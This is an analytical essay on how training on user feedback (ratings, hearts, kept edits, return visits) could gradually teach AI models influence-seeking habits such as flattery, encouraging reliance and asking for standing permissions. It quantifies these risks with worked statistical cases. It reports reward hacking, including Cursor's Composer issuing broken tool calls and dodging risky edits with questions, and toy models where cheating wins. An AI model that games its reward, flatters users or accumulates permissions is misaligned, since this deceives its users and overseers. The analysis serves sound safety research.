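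Meta found a similar association in its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a reward model to a million messages, a tenth of which users had marked with a heart. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users tend to leave one when they end a conversation. The end of the conversation is a common cause of the farewell and the heart. When the developers trained a chatbot against this reward model, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version. That version also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

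Hearts nevertheless rose by 28% in a live test with at least a million prompts per version. The reward model had evidently detected something users like, probably a more cheerful tone. The test doesn't show whether the farewells contributed to the increase.

A coding assistant could acquire a habit of asking for permission in the same way. If the reward model's input included the response but nothing about the project, its score for each request for permission could include the extra percentage point that comes from tidy projects. The policy gradient would then make these requests more common in messy projects too.

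### Old logs with something missing

Importance weighting, the usual correction for old episodes, works only if the log records the old policy's probability of choosing the action it took and everything that probability depended on. Rawat simulates what happens when this information is missing, using decisions to keep or replace an engine. A hidden grade, redrawn each period, gives a newer engine either a 30% or a 70% chance of deteriorating. The operators who produced the log kept engines 25% of the time when the risk was low and 75% of the time when it was high.

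In the log, 60% of the engines that operators kept later deteriorated. If operators had kept every engine regardless of grade, the figure would have been 50%. An analyst relying on the log would value a policy of keeping newer engines at 4.74 instead of the correct 5.34. Recording the grade in the log almost eliminates this error.

An assistant's log could have similar gaps. Suppose an old version asked for standing permission mainly when its stored notes described a trusting user, and the company later deleted the notes for privacy. Trusting users may keep more edits whatever the assistant does, so requests would look more successful in the log than they were. The importance weights could not correct this, because the company could no longer calculate how likely the assistant had been to make each request.

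### When the action decides what counts

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do are not typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were good, while the corrected estimate was 83%. The gap arose because dissatisfied users were much more likely to respond.

In the researchers' simulations, the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Weighting each topic by its share of all conversations and adding rough prior knowledge of how often users click each button reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Without that prior knowledge, the same kind of method was still off by 22 to 33 points.

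Ratings can rank actions wrongly when an action changes which users respond, because the distortion is then not the same for every action. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, 1% of satisfied users leave a thumbs up, and 5% of dissatisfied users leave a thumbs down. Then only 44% of ratings are positive. If a charming apology makes dissatisfied users half as likely to leave a thumbs down, the figure rises to 62%, although nobody is more satisfied. A company that trains only on rated conversations would reward the apology as if it were a large improvement.

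Signals collected without asking users for a rating have the same weakness. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses training on whether users copy a response. Copying suggests approval, but a user may read a useful answer without copying it. People often copy factual answers but rarely copy conversation, even when they enjoyed it.

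Training on whether users copy a reply could favour influence over their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, the most common way for Claude to take over a decision was to write a complete script, such as a message ready to send to a partner. A reply that asks users what they want to say gives them nothing to paste, so the training would favour scripts even if users valued both replies equally.

Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to issue broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer has to issue a correctly formatted tool call to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer never received a negative reward when it issued a broken one.

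Training could not reward the broken calls that had been discarded, so the habit of making them probably grew indirectly. When training makes failed attempts less likely, every alternative becomes more likely, including a broken call. The poor results of broken calls should have counteracted this, but those results were missing from the data. Cursor solved the problem by including the broken calls as negative examples.

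In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward function never penalized further questions, and the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

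Requests for standing permission could become more common for the same reason. If the assistant asks for permission instead of attempting a risky edit, the programmer has no edit to discard. The assistant would avoid a penalty even if the permission never improved anything.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. Both of Composer's exploits were easy to notice, though, because tools failed and edits disappeared. A gradual rise in requests for permission might not affect any measure the company tracks.

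### Users who come, leave or affect one another

Sampling responses from the policy does not randomise who uses the product. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and half of the other 40 leave, satisfaction rises from 60% to 75% even though the product has not improved. A company that compares satisfaction before and after a release could mistake this for an improvement. Training on each new batch avoids that mistake, but it still adapts the model to the users who stayed.

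Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, study how political sorting between assistants can become a feedback loop. They draw on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the assistant Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with 90% from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. The two copies then gave different answers to 12–41% of new questions on which the parties disagree strongly, depending on the type of model. In a smaller test, drawing all feedback from the general population reduced the difference from 32% to 4%.

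The 90:10 split is deliberately extreme, so these figures do not show how far real products drift. But the same loop could operate with flattery. If people who dislike flattery leave, the remaining users' ratings will favour it more, even though every update correctly reflects the current users' preferences.

Comparisons also go wrong when one user's treatment affects another user's outcome, which statisticians call *interference*. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers, which pass between connected people, from competitive ones, which affect rivals.

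Social spillovers can hide influence. If the assistant wins one programmer's trust and she recommends it to her colleagues, they may also keep more of its edits, even in episodes where the assistant did nothing to win trust. If episodes without the action receive half its benefit, the measured effect is halved, and detecting it takes four times as many episodes.

A shared training system can spread the effect of a change from one test group to another. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes A/B tests in which two recommendation algorithms learn from the same pool of data. Each benefits from the data the other generates, so the test does not show how either would perform if the company used it for everyone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) predicts that this kind of leakage will shrink the measured effect of a change to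 video recommendations. The leakage in that experiment was probably limited, since only 10% of users received the change and the platform updated its models in batches.

Influence can look more useful than it is when one agent's gain is another's loss. Suppose several agents share a test server, and reserving it early raises an agent's own chance of success by three percentage points but lowers another agent's by three. The first agent's outcomes would show a three-point benefit, but the company gets no more finished work. Training on each agent's own outcome would teach all of them to reserve the server early.

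### What the thumbs-up data can support

Several of these problems affect the finding in *Who's in Charge?* that conversations with disempowerment potential receive more thumbs up than average. A user who wants validation may be more likely both to prompt such replies and to like them. The pattern held in every domain, so differences between domains such as programming and relationships do not explain it, but differences between users within a domain still could. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user might give a thumbs up for ten helpful replies despite one confident verdict on their partner.

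Users also choose whether to leave a rating. In the example where 44% of ratings are positive, suppose users who seek validation are twice as likely as others to leave a thumbs up when satisfied. Their share of positive ratings would be 62%, even though they are no more satisfied than anyone else.

Changes in who gives feedback also make trends harder to interpret. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year to late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. *Who's in Charge?* offers one possible explanation, which is that better models make fewer basic mistakes. If fewer people complain about such mistakes, personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback even if they are no more common.

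What a model would learn from these ratings depends on how the company used them. If the company applied a policy gradient directly to the ratings, fixed differences between users would cancel, leaving the reply's effect on the user's opinion and on whether they rate at all. If it instead fitted a reward model to the pooled ratings, the whole association between replies and ratings could become part of the reward. Training might then favour emphatic agreement and ready-made verdicts even if users like them no better than the alternatives.

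An experiment could separate these explanations. The company would give randomly chosen users one of two replies to the same kind of request, then ask all of them for an opinion instead of waiting for volunteers.

### Bias can strengthen influence or hide it

A lasting bias can train an assistant into a habit because it pushes the habit in the same direction in every batch, whereas noise changes direction from batch to batch. Larger distortions therefore don't necessarily keep a small influence effect from being learned, as the sceptics might argue. Where the policy's own sampling does not remove the bias, training responds to the sum δ + *b* without separating the two. If asking for standing permission does nothing for programmers but a bias makes it look one percentage point better, the assistant will learn to ask more often and will hold more permissions, whether or not they improve its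 work.

Bias in what gets recorded can also hide influence that works. In the Yahoo! experiment, 93% of the extra sales took place in physical shops, and an estimated 78% came from people who never clicked on an ad. A retailer that counted only online purchases or clicks would have missed most of the effect. Similarly, a record of which edits users keep doesn't include a contract that an assistant wins by persuading a manager, so training cannot reward the persuasion until the company also counts spending.

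## How a learning rule accumulates a signal too weak to test

An experimenter who finds no significant difference between two versions of a product usually drops the idea or collects more data. Training instead updates the model after each batch in whatever direction the rewards favor, without testing whether the evidence is significant. An influence effect far too small for the experimenter to detect therefore still affects each update, and its contribution can add up over many batches.

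### One choice between two actions

Suppose the coding assistant has a single choice, whether to ask for standing permission, and one adjustable number controls it. This number is the *log-odds*, θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of asking. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 1% has log-odds of −4.6. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds of a rare action makes it about 10% more common.

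After each episode, the policy gradient compares the reward *r* with a baseline *b*, usually the average reward, and changes the log-odds by

Δθ = η(r − b)(a − p)

Here *a* is 1 if the assistant asked and 0 if it did not, and η is the *step size*, which the developer chooses. When the programmer keeps the edit, θ rises if the assistant asked and falls slightly if it did not.

A fraction *p* of episodes contain a request, and each contributes (1 − p) times its reward above the baseline. The other episodes each contribute −p times theirs. On average the baseline cancels, and only the difference between the two kinds of episode remains, which is the influence effect δ:

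expected change per episode = ηδp(1 − p)

The change in θ from a single episode varies widely around this average. The reward typically differs from the baseline by σ, and *a* − *p* has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so that change has a standard deviation of about ησ√(p(1 − p)).

Over *N* episodes, the expected changes add up in proportion to *N*, but the random ones partly cancel and grow only as √N. As long as *p* has not changed much, the systematic movement divided by the random movement is

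Nηδp(1 − p) / (ησ√(Np(1 − p))) = d√(Np(1 − p))

This is the expected t-statistic from the sample-size formula. It doesn't depend on the step size, so training needs exactly as many episodes as a test for the signal to exceed the noise by a given factor. But training, unlike a test, has no cutoff. The next table shows the consequences for an action with a standardised effect of 0.01 and a share of 1%.

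| Episodes | Expected t-statistic | Chance that a test finds a significant difference | Chance that training has made the action more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5% | 54% |
| 250,000 | 0.5 | 8% | 69% |
| 1 million | 1 | 17% | 84% |
| 4 million | 2 | 52% | 98% |
| 7.9 million | 2.8 | 80% | 99.7% |

With a million episodes, a test would usually fail to detect the effect, but training would usually move the model in the right direction. The same is true of the model's other habits. If a thousand independent habits each have an expected t-statistic of 0.5, training will move about 690 of them in the direction that raises reward, though an analyst could not confidently identify which ones.

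These figures assume that the developer subtracts a baseline from the reward. Without it, every kept edit would change θ a lot, whatever the assistant had done. Because programmers keep 60% of edits, the variance would be 0.6 instead of 0.24, and training would need 2.5 times as many episodes.

### How far the habit moves

A change in the right direction can still be tiny. With a step size of 0.0002 and an influence effect of half a percentage point, a million episodes raise the log-odds of asking for permission by about 0.01, give or take 0.01. The assistant would then ask in about 1.01% of episodes instead of 1%.

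The average movement is proportional to δ, whereas the sample size for a test is proportional to 1/δ². An effect one-tenth the size therefore needs ten times as many episodes to produce the same average movement, but a hundred times as many to be detected by a test. Noise also accumulates over the extra episodes, so small effects are less dangerous in training than this comparison alone suggests. In the time the effect takes to raise θ by 1, the random movement reaches σ√(η/δ). In the example this is about 0.1, much smaller than the effect. With a step size of 0.02 it would be about 1, as large as the effect.

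To learn an effect a tenth as large equally reliably, the developer would have to make the step size ten times smaller, and training would then take a hundred times as many episodes. The number of episodes needed for reliable learning therefore grows with the inverse square of the effect size, as the sample size does in a statistical test. Developers choose the step size to suit the main task, where effects are large. A step size that lets a model learn to write better code within a week may well be too large for an effect of a hundredth of a percentage point, and the direction in which the model learned that effect would then be mostly luck.

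### Rare actions grow slowly

A small change in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times that amount. The expected growth of the action share per episode is therefore ηδp²(1 − p)², or roughly ηδp² when the action is rare. One factor of *p* comes from how seldom the policy samples the action, and the other from the smaller effect that a given change in log-odds has on a small probability. If one assistant rarely asks for permission and another asks half as often, the second assistant's rate of asking grows about a quarter as fast.

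In the *replicator equation*, the standard model of selection in a population, a gene with share p and a reproductive advantage of ηδ spreads at a rate of ηδp(1 − p). A rare gene grows by a constant percentage each generation, however rare it is, because every carrier gets to reproduce, whereas a rare action's percentage growth is proportional to how common the action is. The table gives how many episodes an action takes to reach a 50% share without noise, for a step size of 0.0002 and an effect of half a percentage point.

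| Starting share | Policy gradient | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 million | 2.2 million |
| 1% | 108 million | 4.6 million |
| 0.1% | 1 billion | 6.9 million |
| 0.01% | 10 billion | 9.2 million |

Under the policy gradient, the action's probability grows slowly at first and then much faster. It takes 51 million episodes to rise from 1% to 2%, but only 57 million more to reach 50%.

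Training methods known as natural policy gradients in effect divide each update by p(1 − p), which makes them as fast as the replicator. This enlarges the noise by the same factor, so the expected t-statistic does not change. For an action with a share of 0.1%, a million episodes would raise the log-odds by 1 on average, but the random movement would be about 3, so most of the change would be random.

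Training cannot reinforce an action that the policy never samples. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* says that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. A language model gives almost every possible response some probability, but an action with a probability of one in a billion would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in 6 million training conversations. It would first have to become more common for another reason, such as resembling something that training already rewards. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* therefore combines selection with the prior likelihood of each pattern, and compares this to Bayesian updating.

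Competition with everything else the model is learning can hold a rare action back further. The research group Geodesic simulated a policy with three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. Each action has an adjustable number, whose average update is the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. The more common of the two high-reward actions therefore gets the larger update, and its lead in probability grows even though both earn the same reward.

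Suppose the coding assistant writes a good edit without a request in 59% of episodes, a good edit with a request in 1%, and a bad edit in 40%. Good edits earn a reward of 1 and bad ones 0. The good edit without a request then receives an update 59 times as large as the one with a request. Requests become rarer at first, even though every edit that came with one was good, and this would still happen if those edits earned an extra half a percentage point of reward. That small difference starts to matter only once bad edits have nearly disappeared and a good edit is hardly better than average.

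Another of Geodesic's simulations suggests that this only delays the outcome. In it, an honest attempt at a task succeeds 80% of the time and a cheat always succeeds. If cheating starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to make honest attempts, then shifts to cheating as training continues. Without sampling noise, the policy in this model always ends up choosing the action with the highest reward.

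It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. A model might decide whether to ask for permission separately from how it writes the edit, in which case the two-action formula would be more accurate. Geodesic lists how the result depends on this choice of mathematical form as an open question and says that toy models don't prove what happens in real ones.

### Equations borrowed from evolution

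The two-action formula treats one habit in isolation. The biologist George Price found a more general equation in 1970 for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in a response, and ω the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait level is

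ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The covariance term is positive if the update favoured responses with more of the trait. The other term covers traits measured inside the model, whose value for the same response changes with the weights. It is zero for any trait that can be read from the response itself, such as whether it asks for permission.

The trait can spread without raising the reward itself if it comes attached to responses that do well for other reasons, which Soubki and colleagues call *hitchhiking*. If the assistant's most careful responses tend to include a request, training on kept edits would spread the requests even if users kept the edits only because of the care. Random sampling of actions doesn't prevent this, because the policy samples whole responses and the reward covers everything in them. The careful response with the request has a positive δ compared with the careless one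 without it, and only an assistant that sometimes produced the care without the request could learn that the request adds nothing.

The Price equation is exact, but Soubki and colleagues note that it accounts for changes between two versions and does not forecast the next one. It also cannot separate selection from luck. If the random rewards in a batch happen to favour requests for permission, ω is higher for responses with requests, and the covariance is positive even though asking has no effect. Telling selection from luck takes repeated runs or the same sample-size calculation as before.

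The covariance can also change during training. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 internal features, some of which correlated with correct answers at the start. The features mostly moved in the direction of their initial correlation but levelled off after three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept rising. The figure of 108 million episodes is based on a constant δ of half a percentage point, which may not be realistic.

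*Physics of RL* presents a toy model, related to the replicator equation, in which the advantage changes with practice. The model divides attempts at a task into those that contain reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't, and gives each kind its own success rate. Practice improves the success rate, and the kind that the policy uses more gets more practice. Reasoning about reward can therefore come to dominate because it works better from the start, or because it starts level and improves faster. Similarly, an assistant might gain little from its first standing permissions and more from later ones as it learns to use them, in which case δ would grow along with *p*.

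The toy model also has many training environments, and a habit learned in one partly transfers to others. The post's main hypothesis is that greater diversity favours reasoning about reward, because such reasoning is useful in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one. In its simulations, the rarer a habit is at the start, the more environments it needs to win out, and the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The post uses reward-seeking as its example but notes that the analysis could equally apply to seeking power as a means to other ends.

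*Physics of RL* leaves out sampling noise, which makes transfer more important for small effects. Suppose a company's episodes fall equally into 100 kinds of project. If the assistant had to learn separately in each kind whether to ask for permission, and the expected t-statistic were 0.28 in each, it would learn in the right direction in only 61% of them. If a single shared habit governs all 100, the effects add up while the noise partly cancels, and the expected t-statistic is 2.8. The assistant could therefore learn a general tendency to acquire permissions even with far too little data to learn any of its specific forms. Sharing can also work against influence, because the habit follows the average effect, and losses from annoyed programmers in half the projects could outweigh the gains in the other half.

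A commenter on the post objected that its model leaves out drawbacks. If reasoning about reward merely uses skills that the AI needs anyway, further training should favour improving those skills and dropping the extra reasoning. Asking for permission has a drawback of this kind, because it takes up some of the programmer's attention.

This line of work is becoming more quantitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models, and they hope measurement will give people a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The most useful such measurement would be of δ for influence-acquiring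 actions.

### Random rewards and identical runs that diverge

Learning works with rewards that are partly random. Soubki and colleagues built an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, which makes 8,192 combinations. Each combination had a hidden quality. Each time the policy tried a combination, it received a random reward of 1 or 0, and higher quality made a 1 more likely. They also labelled some combinations with a trait that was more common among good ones but did not itself affect the chance of a reward of 1.

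Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common policy gradient method that samples several responses to the same prompt. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so how strongly training encourages or discourages an action depends on something close to the standardised effect *d*. Over 2,000 updates, the policy drew about a million samples, an average of 125 coin tosses per combination. In line with the Price equation, the trait rose when it correlated positively with quality and fell when it correlated negatively. It could not rise if no combination had it.

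The experiment shows that a policy can learn from many rewards that are each nearly uninformative. But the correlations in it were much larger than an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, and the researchers did not vary the noise, so it does not show how weak a signal the policy could have learned from. Wrong verdicts increase the amount of data needed for training as much as they do for a test. If a faulty recording system reversed 40% of the verdicts on edits at random, training would need about 25 times as many episodes for the same reliability.

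Noise also moves habits that have no effect on reward. With δ = 0, θ follows a random walk whose typical distance after *N* episodes is ησ√(Np(1 − p)). For an action with a share of 1% and a step size of 0.0002, a million episodes typically move the share up or down by about 1% of its value. With a step size of 0.02, the typical movement multiplies or divides the share by 2.7, so if requests for permission became twice as common under such training, that would not show that they had increased reward.

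In Geodesic's simulations, chance differences early in training grew as training continued. Twenty runs started from the same point, with equal probabilities for the two equally good actions, and ended with very different mixtures of them. An action that the policy happens to sample more in the first few updates becomes more probable, so it is sampled more often and receives larger updates. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs. In the version with cheating, some starting points that were safe without noise for a given length of training became unsafe with it, because a few early samples of the cheat were enough to push the policy toward cheating.

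The same thing happened in a real language model. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt also contained another person's suggestion, and they varied how often it was right. Each run had 1,600 questions with eight responses to each, and they repeated every condition three times.

When the suggestion was right 10% or 25% of the time, the models ended up ignoring it. At 50%, one of the three models learned to follow almost every suggestion, including wrong ones, and at 75% and 90%, two of the three did. A model trained without suggestions reached 99% accuracy, so following was clearly the worse strategy for most of these models. Some learned it anyway, presumably because following suggestions helped before they had learned to do the sums.

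The reward differences here were tens of percentage points, and chance still determined which of two quite different habits the model acquired. If AI influence had an effect of only half a percentage point, chance in the early updates could matter more than the effect until enough episodes accumulated to correct it.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small model choose its own rewards in 60 training runs. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet one ended up claiming human-like feelings and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls it a toy project, and the variation between runs is probably an extreme case, because a model that grades itself can amplify chance differences in its behavior far more than outside feedback would. Users who come to like whatever an assistant happens to do could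 create a weaker version of this feedback loop.

### Pressures in the other direction

So far nothing has opposed the influence effect. In practice, developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original version. The usual penalty is a number β times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the new probability of a response divided by the old one. For the choice between two actions, the push from the reward and the pull of the penalty balance when

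θ = θ₀ + δ/β

where θ₀ is the original log-odds. However much data the company collects, the odds of asking for permission cannot rise by more than a factor of e^(δ/β).

This penalty limits how far a small effect can move the share, but it doesn't block the effect entirely, because it has no pull at the starting point. With an effect of half a percentage point (δ = 0.005) and β = 0.01, the odds rise by a factor of 1.65, so a share of 1% ends at 1.6%. Reaching 50% at the same β would require an effect of at least 4.6 percentage points. With β = 0.001, the original half-point effect raises the share from 1% to 60%.

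The penalty's effect also depends on which version counts as the original. If each release becomes the new reference point, the limit applies to each training cycle separately, and ten cycles that each ran until the forces balanced could together multiply the odds by about 150 (1.65 to the tenth power). A company that updates its model every few hours would not come near that balance in a single cycle, so the penalty would hardly restrain a slow drift in one direction.

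A penalty on the action itself does set a true minimum for δ. If the developer subtracts λ from the reward whenever the assistant asks for permission, the expected change per episode becomes η(δ − λ)p(1 − p). The habit grows only if δ is larger than λ. If δ is smaller, more data makes the habit's decline more certain. Soubki and colleagues suggest a penalty of this form for unwanted traits but do not test it.

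Even a rarely applied penalty can outweigh a small effect. Suppose an automatic reviewer catches only one unnecessary request in a hundred and subtracts 1 from the reward each time, the same amount the programmer's verdict is worth. The average penalty is 0.01 per unnecessary request, twice the influence effect in the running example, so training makes the habit less common. This depends on the reviewer catching all forms of the behaviour about equally often. If it never detects one way of asking, that form carries no penalty and can still spread.

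Safety training with example responses works similarly. An example in which the assistant does not ask lowers θ by ηp, while an ordinary episode raises it by about ηδp on average. With equal step sizes, θ falls on average if the examples make up more than about δ of the training data, or 0.5% here. Williams and Carroll's safety examples failed even when they made up 75% of the data, but the models in their experiment could gain far more than half a percentage point by manipulating users. Examples from other situations may also barely affect this choice. For instance, training a model to refuse a dangerous request may not make it less likely to ask a programmer for standing permission.

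Better ways of doing the task can also counteract influence. If the assistant learns to run tests in a sandbox that needs no permission, a standing permission loses its benefit and δ falls towards zero, even if nobody has recognised the habit as a problem.

### Thresholds in deployed systems, and a boost that outlasted its campaign

Real systems do apply cutoffs, but to whole updates. A company may release a new version only if it passes regression tests or improves retention in an experiment. The cutoff applies to all the changes together, so a version that writes much better code will pass, and its slightly greater tendency to ask for permission will be released too.

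Some learners also don't update on weak signals until enough of them have accumulated. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes an *inaction zone*, in which a recommender keeps its current policy because updating is costly or because the feedback falls below the threshold for retraining. If the system rarely shows a certain kind of video, it gets little evidence about whether users like it, so the feedback may never reach the threshold and the system may never learn that they do.

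An experiment on a large Chinese short-video app in spring 2022 intervened in one such system. The platform had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For each user in a random tenth of its user base, it slightly raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. Each of these users therefore saw at most one boosted clip, in a feed that typically has about 400 videos a day.

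The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use. In the researchers' sample of 200,000 users, late-night use in the treatment group instead rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that once the clips revealed the demand, the system updated its policy and kept recommending related videos.

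Random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but it does not identify the cause. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came through the clips, each additional viewer's time in the app rose by about 13% of the average user's, a large increase for one clip of under 30 seconds. An effect that large and lasting suggests that something amplified it. The recommender is a natural candidate, and the feeds contained more related content afterwards. But users who discovered a celebrity they liked might also have come back and searched for more even if the recommender's policy had not changed.

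If the researchers are right, a temporary change in what a system does can start a habit that its own exploration would not have found. For example, a company might run a two-week test in which an instruction makes its coding assistant ask for standing permission in 10% of episodes instead of 0.1%. By the policy-gradient table, the habit would need 13 million episodes to grow from a 10% share to 50%, compared with a billion from 0.1%. Two weeks might not provide that many episodes, and what the assistant learned could depend on the instruction and disappear when the company removes it. If some of it carried over, later training would start from a higher share, and doubling the share makes the habit grow four times as fast.

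## Four worked cases: effect sizes against deployment volumes

The expected t-statistic, d√(Np(1 − p)), gives a rough idea of whether training could pick up a habit, given guesses for the habit's effect and frequency. The four cases below concern influence over a user's rating, a user's habits, an agent's own permissions and an organisation's decisions. All the inputs in the table are assumed.

| Case | Effect δ (points) | Noise σ | *d* | Action share *p* | Observations *N* | Expected t | *N* needed for a t of 2.8 |
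|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Flattery raises positive ratings | 3 | 0.45 | 0.067 | 5% | 1 million rated conversations | 14.6 | 37,000 |
| B. Encouraged reliance raises next-week return | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 1% | 100 million users | 2.5 | 127 million |
| C. Wider permissions raise later success | 1 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.1% | 10 million linked tasks | 2.5 | 13 million |
| C, with a tenth of the benefit credited | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 0.1% | 10 million linked tasks | 0.25 | 1.26 billion |
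| D. Influence over an organisation raises renewals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 50% | 10,000 organisations | 0.5 | 314,000 |

A test needs a t of 2.8 for 80% power. But if nothing else affects the habit, training would have a 60% chance of moving it in the right direction at a t of 0.25, a 69% chance at 0.5 and a 99% chance at 2.5.

Overestimating the effect by a factor of ten is as serious an error as overestimating the volume, or the share of a rare action, by a factor of a hundred.

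### Flattery and ratings

In case A, the t-statistic is five times the required 2.8. It would still reach 2.8 if flattery raised positive ratings by only 0.6 points, or if the assistant flattered users in only 0.18% of conversations.

The best published figure for the action share is lower than the assumed 5%. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a million conversations and found that about 6% of users were asking what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of those conversations, or about 0.54% of all conversations. This is a minimum, because the study did not count sycophancy in the other conversations. Using 0.54% instead of 5% lowers the t-statistic from 14.6 to 4.9.

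Flattery is also concentrated in a few topics. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, which made up 12% of the requests for guidance. If users rated every topic equally often, a million rated conversations would include roughly 7,200 about relationships. These alone would give a t of 2.5, half the t from the full million, despite being 0.7% of the data.

Users rate few of their conversations, but large products still collect enough ratings to detect small effects. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They rated an answer in about 120 of their 6,300 conversations, or 2%, and the average conversation had 5.7 turns. If ChatGPT's users behaved the same way, the 2.5 billion daily messages that UNU reports would yield a million rated conversations in under three hours. The design effect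 of 2.6 from the earlier example with heavy users would reduce t from 4.9 to 3.0, but a few more hours of data would offset the reduction.

The effect is the most important input because even its sign is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues found an effect on rated quality about five times the one assumed here, while Naveed and Fain found that people trusted an accuracy-first assistant about half a point less than an unmodified one on a five-point scale. In both trials, the comparison was unusually critical or sober.

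*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested a wider range of replies to personal and work conflicts. Participants rated neutral or affirmative replies above critical ones, but their ratings fell again once the replies became sycophantic. In most conditions, they also found the most flattering replies less warm. If an assistant is already affirmative, more flattery could therefore lower its ratings, and training on the same million conversations would then reduce its flattery.

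The choice of outcome signal matters too. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to attract heart reactions, the baseline rate was 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase amounted to 0.028 percentage points, or about 0.009 standard deviations. With a million prompts per version, the t-statistic for that increase was 5.9. A more mildly trained version raised the rate by 9.7%, with a t-statistic of 2.1. Both t-statistics treat every prompt as independent, although the company randomised users. If correlation within users halved the effective sample, the milder version's t-statistic would fall to 1.5 and its gain would no longer be significant.

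Suppose flattery in 5% of messages raised the rate of hearts by the same 28%. A million messages would give a t-statistic of only 1.9, compared with 14.6 in case A, and about 2.1 million would raise it to 2.8. But the company wouldn't have to wait for ratings, because a message without a heart also counts as an outcome.

### Encouraged reliance and return visits

In case B, suppose an assistant encourages 1% of its users each week to bring it all their decisions, and this raises their chance of returning the next week from 80% to 80.1%. With 100 million users, the t-statistic is 2.5, so the effect is detectable but with little margin. Halving the effect reduces the t-statistic to 1.2. Cutting the share of users encouraged to 0.1% instead reduces it to 0.8.

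Companies do choose models by this kind of outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that daily and weekly return rates had reportedly become key measures of ChatGPT's success. In April 2025, OpenAI tested several candidate updates to its GPT-4o model. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees quoted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. Neither account gives the size of the increase, and comparing whole versions cannot show how much of it came from flattery.

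If OpenAI used a return outcome from each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, one week of data would give a t-statistic of 8.6. That would be expensive, and Nie and colleagues say Meta has too much daily traffic to train on all of it. Using a tenth of OpenAI's users would give a t-statistic of 2.7.

The evidence about the action share is only indirect. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance, such as a user asking what to do before almost every action. These conversations make up about 0.26% of its sample of 1.5 million, though they include users who became reliant without any encouragement. Using 0.26% as the action share halves the t-statistic to 1.3 and raises the number of users needed to about 480 million.

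The effect on return is the hardest input to replace with a measurement. Han and colleagues compared people by the share of the chatbot's messages they gave hearts to on their first day. People whose share was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. With a return rate of 80%, that would be a gain of 1.2 percentage points, twelve times the assumed effect. But people who already like a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to come back. The researchers controlled for some first-day behaviour, such as the number of prompts, but this probably does not remove the difference.

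Results from product experiments suggest that 0.1 points may be too large an effect to expect from one piece of encouragement. It is a relative gain of 0.125% for the user who received the encouragement, whereas Kuaishou's entire new recommendation model raised seven-day retention by at most 0.07% for the average user.

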